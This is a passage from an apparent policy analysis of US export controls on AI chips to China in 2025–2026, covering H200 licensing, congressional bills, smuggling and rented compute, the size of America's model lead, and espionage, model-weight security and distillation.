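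In August Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD would give the US government 15% of their revenue from these chips in China. The legal basis was weak, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for licence applications. Nvidia told investors that officials expected 15% or more but had published no regulation requiring it.

The dispute over the 15% mattered little, because Beijing was already discouraging purchases. Nvidia's H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October. Fifteen percent of the October quarter's sales is about $7.5 million.

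### The rule of January 2026

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China for a 25% fee, as JD Supra recounts. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. It replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so the bureau seems to have set the TPP limit just high enough to include a chip that Trump had already promised to allow.

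The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity from chips for American users. Total shipments of a chip model to China may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely.

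The cap compared sales of only one chip model. American companies were moving to newer chips, so the rule did not limit China to a fixed share of America's total computing power, a limit the House Select Committee had proposed in 2025.

The new policy covered only exports from the United States, and TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia had to bring the chips into the country first. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) points out that Washington raised its tariff on semiconductors using the same performance thresholds as the export policy. The government could then collect its 25% as a tax on imports, which the Constitution allows.

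| Period | Most capable Nvidia AI chip open to China | TPP | American terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 to April 2025 | H20 | 2,368 | No licence needed |
| April to August 2025 | Weaker chips with slower memory | Below 2,368 | H20 needs a licence, and none granted |
| August 2025 to January 2026 | H20 | 2,368 | Licence, with 15% of revenue expected |
| Since January 2026 | H200 | 15,840 | Licence, with a 25% tariff |

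Washington has been steadier about Blackwell, the chip generation after the H200's. The B200, a Blackwell chip, has a TPP of about 36,000. Trump said in August 2025 that he might allow a version with 30% to 50% less performance, but he never did. When he approved the H200, it was one generation behind the best chips Nvidia was selling. Blackwell has been one generation behind since Nvidia began shipping its Vera Rubin chips in 2026, so by the same standard he could have approved it. But Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could license, and credited Trump with a "very firm line" in remarks carried by The Straits Times.

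### Beijing's restrictions

China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025, about two weeks after the company announced that H20 sales would resume. The regulator asked whether the chip had hidden functions that could track it or shut it down, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking devices in exported chips. Nvidia denied that the chip had any such functions. In August Chinese officials pressed companies to explain why they needed H20s instead of domestic chips, and in September told them to stop buying certain other Nvidia products.

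Beijing treated the H200 less harshly. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* cites a July 2026 report by the news site The Information that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could get permission to buy limited numbers for training. According to that report, Beijing wanted Chinese chips to have priority for running models, and total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips. This division makes sense for a government building its own industry, because Nvidia's chips and software are hardest to replace in training, while running models gives Chinese chipmakers a large market for products that are not quite as good.

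The first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent that summer. Chinese officials licensed each import separately, and most of the chips the US allowed each company to buy had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

Bessent said in November that there was a "paucity of orders" for the H200. American licence records suggest that Chinese companies wanted the chips but lacked their government's permission to buy them. Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that Nvidia and AMD applied to export 3.4 million AI chips to China, including about 950,000 for Alibaba. CNA reported that a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan, about $900,000, on China's unofficial market in October 2026, three times as much as a year earlier. ByteDance,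 Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card that complied with American rules.

Lutnick's hope of getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology may therefore have been right about the developers, but it overlooked their government.

### How many chips arrived

BIS approved nearly 880,000 of the 3.4 million chips, counting AMD's chips as well as Nvidia's. Goel reported in *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms* that Tencent got permission for 150,000, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000. The Pentagon had listed Tencent as a Chinese military company in January 2025, a year before the licensing rule took effect, and added the other three in June 2026.

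EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) noted that the entries, which run to May 2026, are marked "Approved, not shipped". Nvidia's accounts give a better idea of how many chips were delivered. It sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. In the previous quarter, such sales were less than 1% of its data-centre revenue, or under $0.9 billion. If each chip sold for about $27,000, Nvidia sold at most about 120,000 over the two quarters.

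Most of those chips may not have reached the mainland. CNA's sources said that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, which suggests a total in the tens of thousands, plus small quantities by indirect routes. The sources also said that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. That is five times as many as Nvidia's accounts seem to show it had sold, so either Nvidia had not yet booked most of them as sales or the figure is too high.

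The American lead depends greatly on how many of the approved chips are delivered. As an invented example, suppose the United States had chips equal to 10 million H200s and China had the equivalent of 1 million. By the formula given earlier for the entente, with effective compute growing fourfold a year, the United States would be about 20 months ahead. If all 880,000 approved chips arrived, its lead would fall to between 14 and 15 months. If only 50,000 arrived, its lead would shrink by about two weeks.

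On 17 November 2026 Nvidia said it was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The company gave no reason. Washington had not withdrawn its permission, so by then Nvidia's decision and Beijing's import limits were restricting China's supply of these chips, which an entente strategy would expect American policy to do.

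### Why Washington changed its mind

Lobbying, money, the trade truce and the belief that sales would keep China dependent all encouraged the United States to allow chip sales, but each explains a different part of what happened.

Huang was perhaps the strongest advocate in Washington for selling AI hardware to China, according to The Business Times' *AI chips, rare earths and trade* (2026), and he was close to Trump. He lobbied for months before the H200 decision. But his influence had limits, since Nvidia also asked for permission to sell Blackwell chips and didn't get it.

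The government's share of chip sales was too small to explain much of the change in policy. In the arrangement's best three months, a 25% share of $2.4 billion in sales came to $600 million. Even if Nvidia and AMD had sold all 880,000 approved chips at $27,000 each, the government would have collected about $6 billion, roughly a thousandth of its annual revenue. The payments did make the policy easier to defend. Trump said it would "benefit American taxpayers", as quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

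The trade talks explain the H20's return well, since Lutnick connected it to magnets, but they explain the H200's approval less well. Trump approved H200 sales five weeks after meeting Xi in Busan, which makes the decision look like a concession, but China then kept most of the chips out. Beijing may still have valued the decision as a sign that American controls were open to bargaining.

BIS head Jeffrey Kessler officially justified the January rule by saying that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem." The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said he also pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. That fits a sincere belief in keeping Chinese developers on American chips, but the rule fits it badly because its cap on the number sold, laboratory tests and 25% tariff make the chips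 scarcer or more expensive than they need to be. The rule looks more like a compromise between officials who supported the sales and those who opposed them.

The trade truce was therefore probably the main reason the H20 returned. The H200's approval probably owed most to Huang's lobbying and the belief that sales would keep China dependent on American chips. China's leverage over rare earths is the bigger worry for an entente, because replacing Chinese supply requires new mines and magnet factories that take years to build, while a company's influence can disappear in a week. China used that leverage again in October 2025, when it announced much wider rare-earth controls shortly before the bargain at Busan.

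China could still threaten American mineral supplies in November 2026. Its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was suspended only until late that month, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against the newest American chip rule, according to The Straits Times. Washington had issued that rule despite the risk to its mineral supplies, so China's leverage does not let it block every American restriction.

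### The bills in Congress

Many members of Congress wanted a stricter policy than Trump's. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that the Chinese Communist Party "would likely overtake us in the AI arms race" if Nvidia sold to it freely (quoted in Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200*, 2026). His argument is close to the entente strategy's main argument about chips, but it does not include using a lead to make AI safer.

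Mast had introduced the AI Overwatch Act in December 2025, eleven days after Trump's announcement. The bill would let Congress review sales of AI chips to adversaries much as it reviews arms sales, and the draft covered any chip at least as capable as the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025). His committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January 2026, after adding a two-year ban on Blackwell sales to China, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026). David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, publicly criticised the bill, according to The Star's *US lawmakers seek oversight of AI chip sales after Nvidia’s China win* (2026).

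A large committee majority did not guarantee that a bill would become law. In 2025 the Gain AI Act would have given American companies the first chance to buy AI chips bound for China. Nvidia, with White House backing, got it removed from the annual defence bill. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add three new measures to the next defence bill, and Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

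All three measures then passed the stage at which the Gain AI Act had failed. On 3 December 2026 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval they needed to enter the final text of the defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet voted on the bill, though it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

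| Bill | What it would do | Change on the way |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Gives Congress a larger role in chip exports; bans Blackwell-level sales to China for at least 18 months | The House committee's ban was for two years |
| Chip Security Act | Requires a way to track the location or inventory of advanced AI chips sent abroad | Few changes |
| Match Act | Presses allies to restrict chipmaking tools, then extends American controls to them | Firms could service restricted tools in China with American permission; an earlier text banned it |

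Nvidia's opposition had weakened by then. It signalled that it might support government limits on exports to adversaries, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, and said it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its tracking software. The scandal that briefly removed Huang from his job that autumn contributed heavily to this shift, so it is hard to say whether the shift will last.

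Even if all three bills pass, the AI Overwatch Act's ban would not end H200 sales, because it would cover only chips that Trump already refuses to sell. Unless Congress renewed it, an 18-month ban that began in December 2026 would expire in June 2028, seven months before a new president takes office. Congressional review might outlast the ban and could make it harder for later administrations to loosen the rules.

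### What consistent denial would have looked like

If the US government had been set on denying China chips, it would have limited memory bandwidth as well as total processing performance in October 2023, before Nvidia sold any H20s. It would have published the limits in a rule for every company, instead of sending Nvidia a letter 18 months later. Nvidia might then have avoided a $4.5 billion charge, because it would not have built H20s for China.

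The government would also have kept those limits out of trade talks, even when car factories ran short of magnets. To avoid serious harm, it would have needed stockpiles and other suppliers before the dispute began. The United States did not launch Pax Silica, its supply-chain coalition, until December 2025. A fixed limit would have become stricter each year as American companies moved to better chips, but the Trump administration raised the effective limit almost sevenfold in nine months.

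A consistent American policy on chip sales would have had drawbacks. China might have withheld magnets for longer, and without the truce, the trade consultations that led to the AI dialogue of September 2026 might not have taken place.

Amodei compared the H200 decision to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The record supports his complaint about American policymakers, but it also weakens the case for his entente strategy, which needs those same policymakers to keep restricting chip sales for years. The entente's supporters can reply that Washington never sold Blackwell chips to China, and that Congress was close to writing that refusal into law. The refusal is evidence in their favour, but it would be stronger evidence if China had offered something valuable in exchange for Blackwell and Washington had turned it down.

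For MIRI and other treaty advocates, knowing where chips are matters more than keeping China's supply small. The January rule gave American officials the number of chips approved for each buyer, along with test results and lists of remote users. Inspectors could use such records if most chips go through official channels. The Chip Security Act would add tracking, which Hendrycks and his co-authors also want. H200 sales matter less to their theory of deterrence, although having more chips would give China less reason to fear an American breakthrough, and therefore to sabotage one.

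## Smuggling, rented computing power and the size of the American lead

Few H200s reached mainland China in 2026, but Chinese developers used many other American chips, which they rented in South-East Asia or bought from smugglers. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated in October that renting supplied about 24% of China's AI computing power and smuggling about 22%, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint. If so, nearly half of China's supply came by routes that American controls had failed to close. The best Chinese models were then about six months behind the best American ones, and supporters of the entente strategy need to know whether that lead is large enough to use.

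### Where China's computing power comes from

Analysts add up different chips by converting them to the number of Nvidia H100s that would do the same work. IFP put China's total at the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s in late 2026 and expected 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews, a Russian technology site. By IFP's percentages, capacity rented abroad and smuggled chips each supplied a little over 1 million of the 4.6 million, and Chinese-made chips and legal imports together supplied about 2.5 million.

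Cloud companies don't publish lists of their customers, so estimates of how much computing power China rents vary widely. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts the rented share at about a fifth of China's total in November 2026. In April ChinaTalk had put it at more than a third, and the change came with a new model of China's chip supply. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents, which is too wide to be much use as an estimate. IFP and ChinaTalk agree more closely on the amount, which ChinaTalk puts at about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, than on the share. IFP also campaigns for tighter controls, so ChinaTalk's lower share is a useful check on IFP's.

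Other cross-checks are weaker than they look. In April, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated about 2.7 million H100-equivalents by counting chips. The next day, a colleague estimated 2.8 million from how much work Chinese AI companies do. The colleague already knew the first answer and admitted in ChinaTalk that the second method involved much more guessing.

Chinese factories cannot yet replace American chips. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will provide less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's. Without foreign memory chips, that figure could fall to about 1% by 2028. It can fall even if Huawei's output grows, because Nvidia's output is growing faster.

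SMIC, the foundry that makes Huawei's chips, does not have ASML's best machines. In September 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, estimated that 26% of SMIC's most advanced chips worked, against 90% at TSMC. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* reports that CNAS rated Huawei's newest Ascend chip as equal to roughly half an H100. The 750,000 chips that Huawei expected to make in 2026 would therefore equal about 375,000 H100s, or 8% of IFP's total for China. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumed a far higher output of two million chips in 2026, and still put Huawei's computing power at only 4% of Nvidia's.

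### What anyone knows about smuggling

Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought China the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power. At the top of the range, most of China's AI chips would have been smuggled. CNAS (2025) had earlier estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, but that the number could be as low as 10,000.

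Investigators have documented far less. C4ADS, an American non-profit that traces illicit trade, found 56 chips worth $1.7 million that Chinese research institutions had bought over about half a year. It found another $13.4 million worth of chips that passed through countries such as Vietnam and Malaysia between 2022 and 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. These are minimum figures, because C4ADS counted only chips named explicitly in the records.

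Trade statistics suggest smuggling on a much larger scale. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the $3.2 billion gap consistent with smuggling. That sum would pay for roughly 100,000 H100s at the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, which is less than a sixth of Epoch's median estimate of smuggled chips. The rest of the estimate depends on other routes and on assumptions about undetected smuggling.

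Inspectors have been easy to fool. In December 2025 an American officer went to a warehouse in South-East Asia to check on a company's Nvidia servers. According to an indictment, the company showed the officer dummy servers with stickers peeled from the real machines. Prosecutors say the company had sent at least $510 million of servers to China. The United States had eight export-control officers abroad that year and expected to have 20 by the end of 2026.

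### The rule on rented chips

American officials had known for years that Chinese companies could rent chips they were not allowed to buy. The Carnegie Endowment suggested in May 2026 that officials may have left this loophole open on purpose. Renting let them see what Chinese companies were doing, kept business for American suppliers, and gave Washington something it could later threaten to cut off.

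The Biden administration had tried a broader approach with its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies could buy chips almost freely, countries under American arms embargoes could buy hardly any, and most others, including Malaysia, would have had quotas. The rule also controlled exports of the trained parameters of the most capable closed models. Companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts. The administration took 18 months to produce a replacement. Between January and October 2026 alone, data centres with probable Chinese tenants in Johor, Malaysia, and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam added computing power equivalent to about 700,000 H100s, by ChinaTalk's count.

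The replacement is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which BIS released on 16 November and put into force on 19 November. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP", the sum of the chips' total processing performance. The H200 has a TPP of 15,840:

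12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 760 chips

That is nearly 50 times the size at which MIRI's draft treaty would require a cluster to be monitored. Running at half their peak speed, 760 H200s could repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1 in about four months, but a run of 10²⁶ operations would take them more than eight years. Chinese companies can therefore still rent enough computing power for research and smaller models, but not enough to train frontier models.

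Several provisions make the limit harder to evade. BIS adds together data centres that share work over a network, so an owner can't avoid the limit by splitting one large cluster among several buildings. As under the 2023 rules, Chinese-owned companies count as Chinese wherever they are based. The new rule also counts a foreign customer's computing if the customer trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. If a data centre's operator won't name its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about a forbidden use, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

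The rule also covers chips that Nvidia delivered long ago. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face export restrictions. Separately, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the end user is, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States and the exporter files monthly reports.

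The rule exempts computing used only for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos a customer sees. ChinaTalk notes that the company running the two largest sites in Johor gets 69% of its revenue from a single customer, probably ByteDance, which owns TikTok. ByteDance both recommends videos and builds advanced models, so an inspector would have trouble telling which of the two a chip had been used for. The exemption's terms are also uncertain, because the rule's preamble seems to require a licence for these systems after 90 days, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

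BIS will decide licences case by case and hasn't said what it will consider, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Data centres inside the United States appear to fall outside the new control, so a Chinese company that lost access to chips in Johor could try to rent chips in Virginia. The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model parameters, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

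BIS now claims that the 2023 rules already required a licence where a Chinese company was the main remote user of a data centre. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks this as a ban that nobody had noticed. If BIS is right, much of the renting since 2023 was illegal, and the US government let it grow to a fifth or a quarter of China's supply of computing power. That would be worse for the entente than a gap in the law, which governments can fix by writing a rule.

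### Megaspeed and Nvidia's chief executive

A scandal at Nvidia gave the government a reason to hurry. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive a few days before BIS released the rule, after reports about his relationships with employees and with a businesswoman linked to Megaspeed. Megaspeed is a Singapore company that has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. Huang has admitted the affair with the businesswoman, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. The Commerce and Justice departments have confirmed that they are criminally investigating Megaspeed.

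The more serious claims remain allegations. The New York Times reported that American officials believe China recruited the businesswoman to gather information and perhaps to promote sales of Nvidia's best chips. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that some of Megaspeed's chips may have gone to China. HeadTopics' *Trump administration blacklists Megaspeed and tightens Nvidia chip export rules to China* says the government has put the company on the Entity List, but the article is a machine-compiled account of other outlets' reporting and should be treated with caution.

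Trump pressed Nvidia's board to take Huang back, and he returned 11 days after leaving. Trump's intervention matters for the rule because the rule's effect depends on enforcement. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting, but the Commerce Department decides on licences, and critics accuse Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick of stalling action against smuggling. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, told the Wall Street Journal that even "half-hearted enforcement" would make a big difference.

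Some companies changed their plans before any enforcement began. The day after the rule took effect, the Malaysian arm of Damac, a Dubai data-centre company, gave up its deposit on a $49 million land deal it had announced four days earlier. Oracle had already cancelled a reported plan to lease 100,000 chips to Tencent. Aolani, a Singapore cloud company whose main customer is ByteDance, wants American companies to make up at least 70% of its customers by mid-2027.

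### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single Capabilities Index. Analysts can use it to measure China's lag by finding when an American model first reached the best Chinese model's current score. IFP estimated the lag at about six and a half months in October 2026. Epoch found a gap of six to seven months between Zhipu's GLM 5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*.

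Developers' own test results tend to be more favorable to their models. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, it published 35 test results. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. But a joint American and British government assessment found K3 significantly below the latest American models at hacking (Heffernan, 2026, *United States vs China*). In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had also found that the best American model it tested solved over 20% more software engineering and cybersecurity tasks than DeepSeek's best model. Companies choose which results to publish, and governments care more about hacking than most customers do, so government tests may be the better guide to whether a lead matters militarily.

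By late November some reports suggested that the gap might grow to nine months. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on an index run by Artificial Analysis, while the best Chinese model scored 47. Zhipu had also reportedly delayed new models because it had lost access to chips. But Artificial Analysis had changed its method in recent weeks, so its earlier scores are a poor comparison. The rule had also been in force for only days, too short a time to affect models already on sale.

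All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. If American companies hold back stronger models than their Chinese rivals do, the true lead is longer than the published one.

### Why the measures disagree

The size of the American advantage looks very different depending on the measure. Two of the figures below come from a Chinese research group, as reported in the Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest* (2026). The figure for new computing power comes from Epoch, as reported in Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*.

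| What is compared | American advantage |
|---|---|
| All AI-related spending, 2026 | About 4 to 1 |
| Investment by large technology companies, 2026 | About 8 to 1 |
| New computing power installed, 2022 to June 2026 | More than 7 to 1 |
| Computing power for training | About 16 to 1 |
| Ability of the best models | About 6.5 months |

In the count of new computing power, chips are counted in the country where they are located, so China's total excludes the computing power that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia. The 16-to-1 ratio covers only training, in which American companies invest especially heavily.

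Even a large advantage in computing power gives a modest lead in time. By the formula given earlier for the entente, a 16-to-1 advantage gives a lead of about 13 months if effective compute grows twelvefold a year. IFP also calculated 13 months. The observed lead was six and a half months, and IFP attributed most of the difference to distillation, in which Chinese developers train their models on the outputs of American models.

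Market share is another measure of the American lead. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many each week, and China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Yet Chinese models often handle the most text on OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers choose among many companies' models, because they are cheap and many jobs don't need the best model. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) warns that China could therefore build up advantages in industry even if controls on training worked perfectly. On Jeffrey Ding's theory, those advantages might matter more than a lag of a few months.

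Estimates of what the new rule will achieve have the same problem. ChinaTalk calculates that renting provides a third of the computing power China can use to train its most advanced models. If China lost all of it, the remaining supply would have to grow 1.5-fold to recover, and the entente formula gives the time that would take. IFP forecasts that China's stock of chips will grow about 1.9-fold in a year, which implies a delay of seven and a half months. But if Chinese developers also make their methods four times as efficient each year, they would recover in about two and a half months. ChinaTalk's headline figure of six months is a delay in computing power, and ChinaTalk says the gap in ability is probably narrower.

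### Whether six months is enough

In the earlier example of the entente, making superintelligence safe took six months. A country with a lead of six and a half months could finish that work with two weeks to spare, provided it knew the size of its lead almost exactly. The estimates above are much less precise than that. Adding two and a half months would help, but the lead would still be too short for a safety programme that took a year.

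Nobody seems to have decided how far ahead of China the United States must be before it can slow down. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, put this question to people in Washington and got no clear answer. Without a target, any lead can look too small to allow a slowdown. David Sacks, for instance, has said that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China", and concluded that every month counts.

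### What to measure in 2027

Developers take months to train and release a model, so Chinese models released in early 2027 will mostly have been trained on chips rented before the February deadline. The second half of the year will be a fairer test of the rule. If the lag on an unchanged version of Epoch's index reached at least nine months by December, that would be good evidence that the rule had widened it.

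American companies are also making distillation harder, which could widen the gap by itself. Comparing Chinese developers with one another would help to separate this effect from that of lost computing power. ByteDance and Alibaba have rented a lot of computing power abroad, while DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's chips. If ByteDance and Alibaba fall behind other Chinese developers, lost computing power is the more likely cause. If all the Chinese developers fall behind American companies at the same rate, the cause is more likely to be the curbs on distillation or faster progress in the United States.

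Chip counts would give an earlier answer. Before the rule, IFP expected China to be renting the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s by the end of 2027. If renting stopped completely and nothing replaced it, China's total would fall from the expected 8.8 million to about 6 million, still more than it had in 2026. The number of licences BIS grants and the computing power companies report under the recommender exemption would show how much legal renting continues.

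Smuggling needs watching just as closely, because some data-centre owners who lose their Chinese customers may find it more profitable to sell their chips into China. Signs of this would include a wider mismatch between Chinese and Malaysian trade figures, or a fall in the price of Nvidia servers on China's unofficial market while legal supply was shrinking. If a million chips moved from Johor to mainland China, the country would have as much computing power as before, but American officials could no longer inspect the chips or threaten their owners.

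## Espionage, distillation and the movement of researchers

Chinese developers can shorten America's lead of about six months by stealing secrets, distilling stronger models (training on their answers), and hiring people who have worked in the United States. Distillation probably helped them most in 2026. A stolen copy of a frontier model would help them far more, but nobody has publicly documented China stealing one.

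### Linwei Ding and Google

Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, joined Google in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he copied more than 2,000 pages of the company's confidential documents to a personal account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The documents described the chips Google designs for AI, a network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another, Zhisuan. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

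In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires an intent to benefit a foreign government. The judge threw out the espionage convictions in August because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that he would help the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). On 1 September he sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison. The standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too lenient, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* The Justice Department is appealing against the acquittals, and Ding against his conviction.

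In October, the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the start-up programme MiraclePlus and three firms linked to it. The department said MiraclePlus had funded Zhisuan in return for a stake, which MiraclePlus denies, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. China's Commerce Ministry replied that the country's AI achievements had "nothing to do with the so-called ‘stealing of trade secrets,’" as quoted in the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

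Ding's documents could have saved a Chinese company a lot of engineering, especially in software. The chip designs would have been less useful, because China's foundries have trouble making such chips in quantity. None of the trade secrets in the case was a trained model. The case is evidence that one employee could take valuable secrets from a leading American company for almost a year. It is much weaker evidence that Beijing directs such thefts, though the court ruled only on what Ding knew and intended.

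### How well laboratories protect their models

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who copies them has the model. GLM-5.5, which the Chinese developer Zhipu was preparing in late 2026, has about 3 trillion weights. At one byte each, they would fill three terabytes, which a thief could copy over a connection of one gigabit a second in under seven hours. If the owner limited outgoing traffic to 10 megabits a second, the theft would take four weeks, and security staff would have a good chance of noticing it.

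RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024) identifies 38 ways to attack a laboratory and defines five levels of security, each meant to stop attackers up to a certain strength.

| Level | Strongest attacker it should stop | Attacker's budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A skilled professional working alone | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal gang or an insider | Up to $1 million |
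| SL4 | A leading state's ordinary operation | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | A leading state's top-priority operation | Up to $1 billion |

Nevo and colleagues thought that no company could reach SL5 at the time, and that reaching it would take help from national security agencies. The standard Anthropic adopted in May 2025 is closest to SL3. Anthropic meant it to stop most criminals and ordinary insiders, but not states that specifically targeted its models. Google DeepMind's September 2025 safety framework recommended SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. No leading developer appears to have claimed publicly that it could stop a top-priority Chinese operation.

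These standards are too low for the entente strategy. If AI that can automate research would decide which country dominates the world, China would make stealing it a top priority and would spend more than $10 million on the attempt. SL4 would then be one level too low when security mattered most.

The known losses are less serious. The New York Times later reported that in early 2023 a hacker read OpenAI employees' internal discussions of their technology but did not reach the systems where the company builds its models. Someone also leaked the weights of Meta's first Llama model that year, after Meta had given them to approved researchers. In September 2026 Google's threat analysts said hackers were increasingly targeting AI companies' assets, including weights, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. The lack of a known theft by China is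 only mildly reassuring, since a competent spy agency would try to hide it.

Anyone who stole a model would still need chips to run it. If the United States had 11 times China's computing power, as in the estimate that Anthropic cites, it could run about 11 times as many copies of the same model. That advantage would still matter if progress depended on thousands of AIs doing research, but it would matter less if the thief wanted the model for hacking, where a few copies might be enough.

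### How distillation works

To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions, keeps the good answers, and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described a small example in November 2024. According to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, they chose about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a model made by Alibaba. Developers everywhere use distillation, most often to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models.

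Distillation works best for skills the teacher model can demonstrate step by step. In January 2025 DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, mostly written by its R1 model, to train smaller models. One of these solved about 73% of the problems in a mathematics competition set. The same starting model solved 47% when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error instead. The teacher had already found methods that the student would have needed a lot of computing power to discover.

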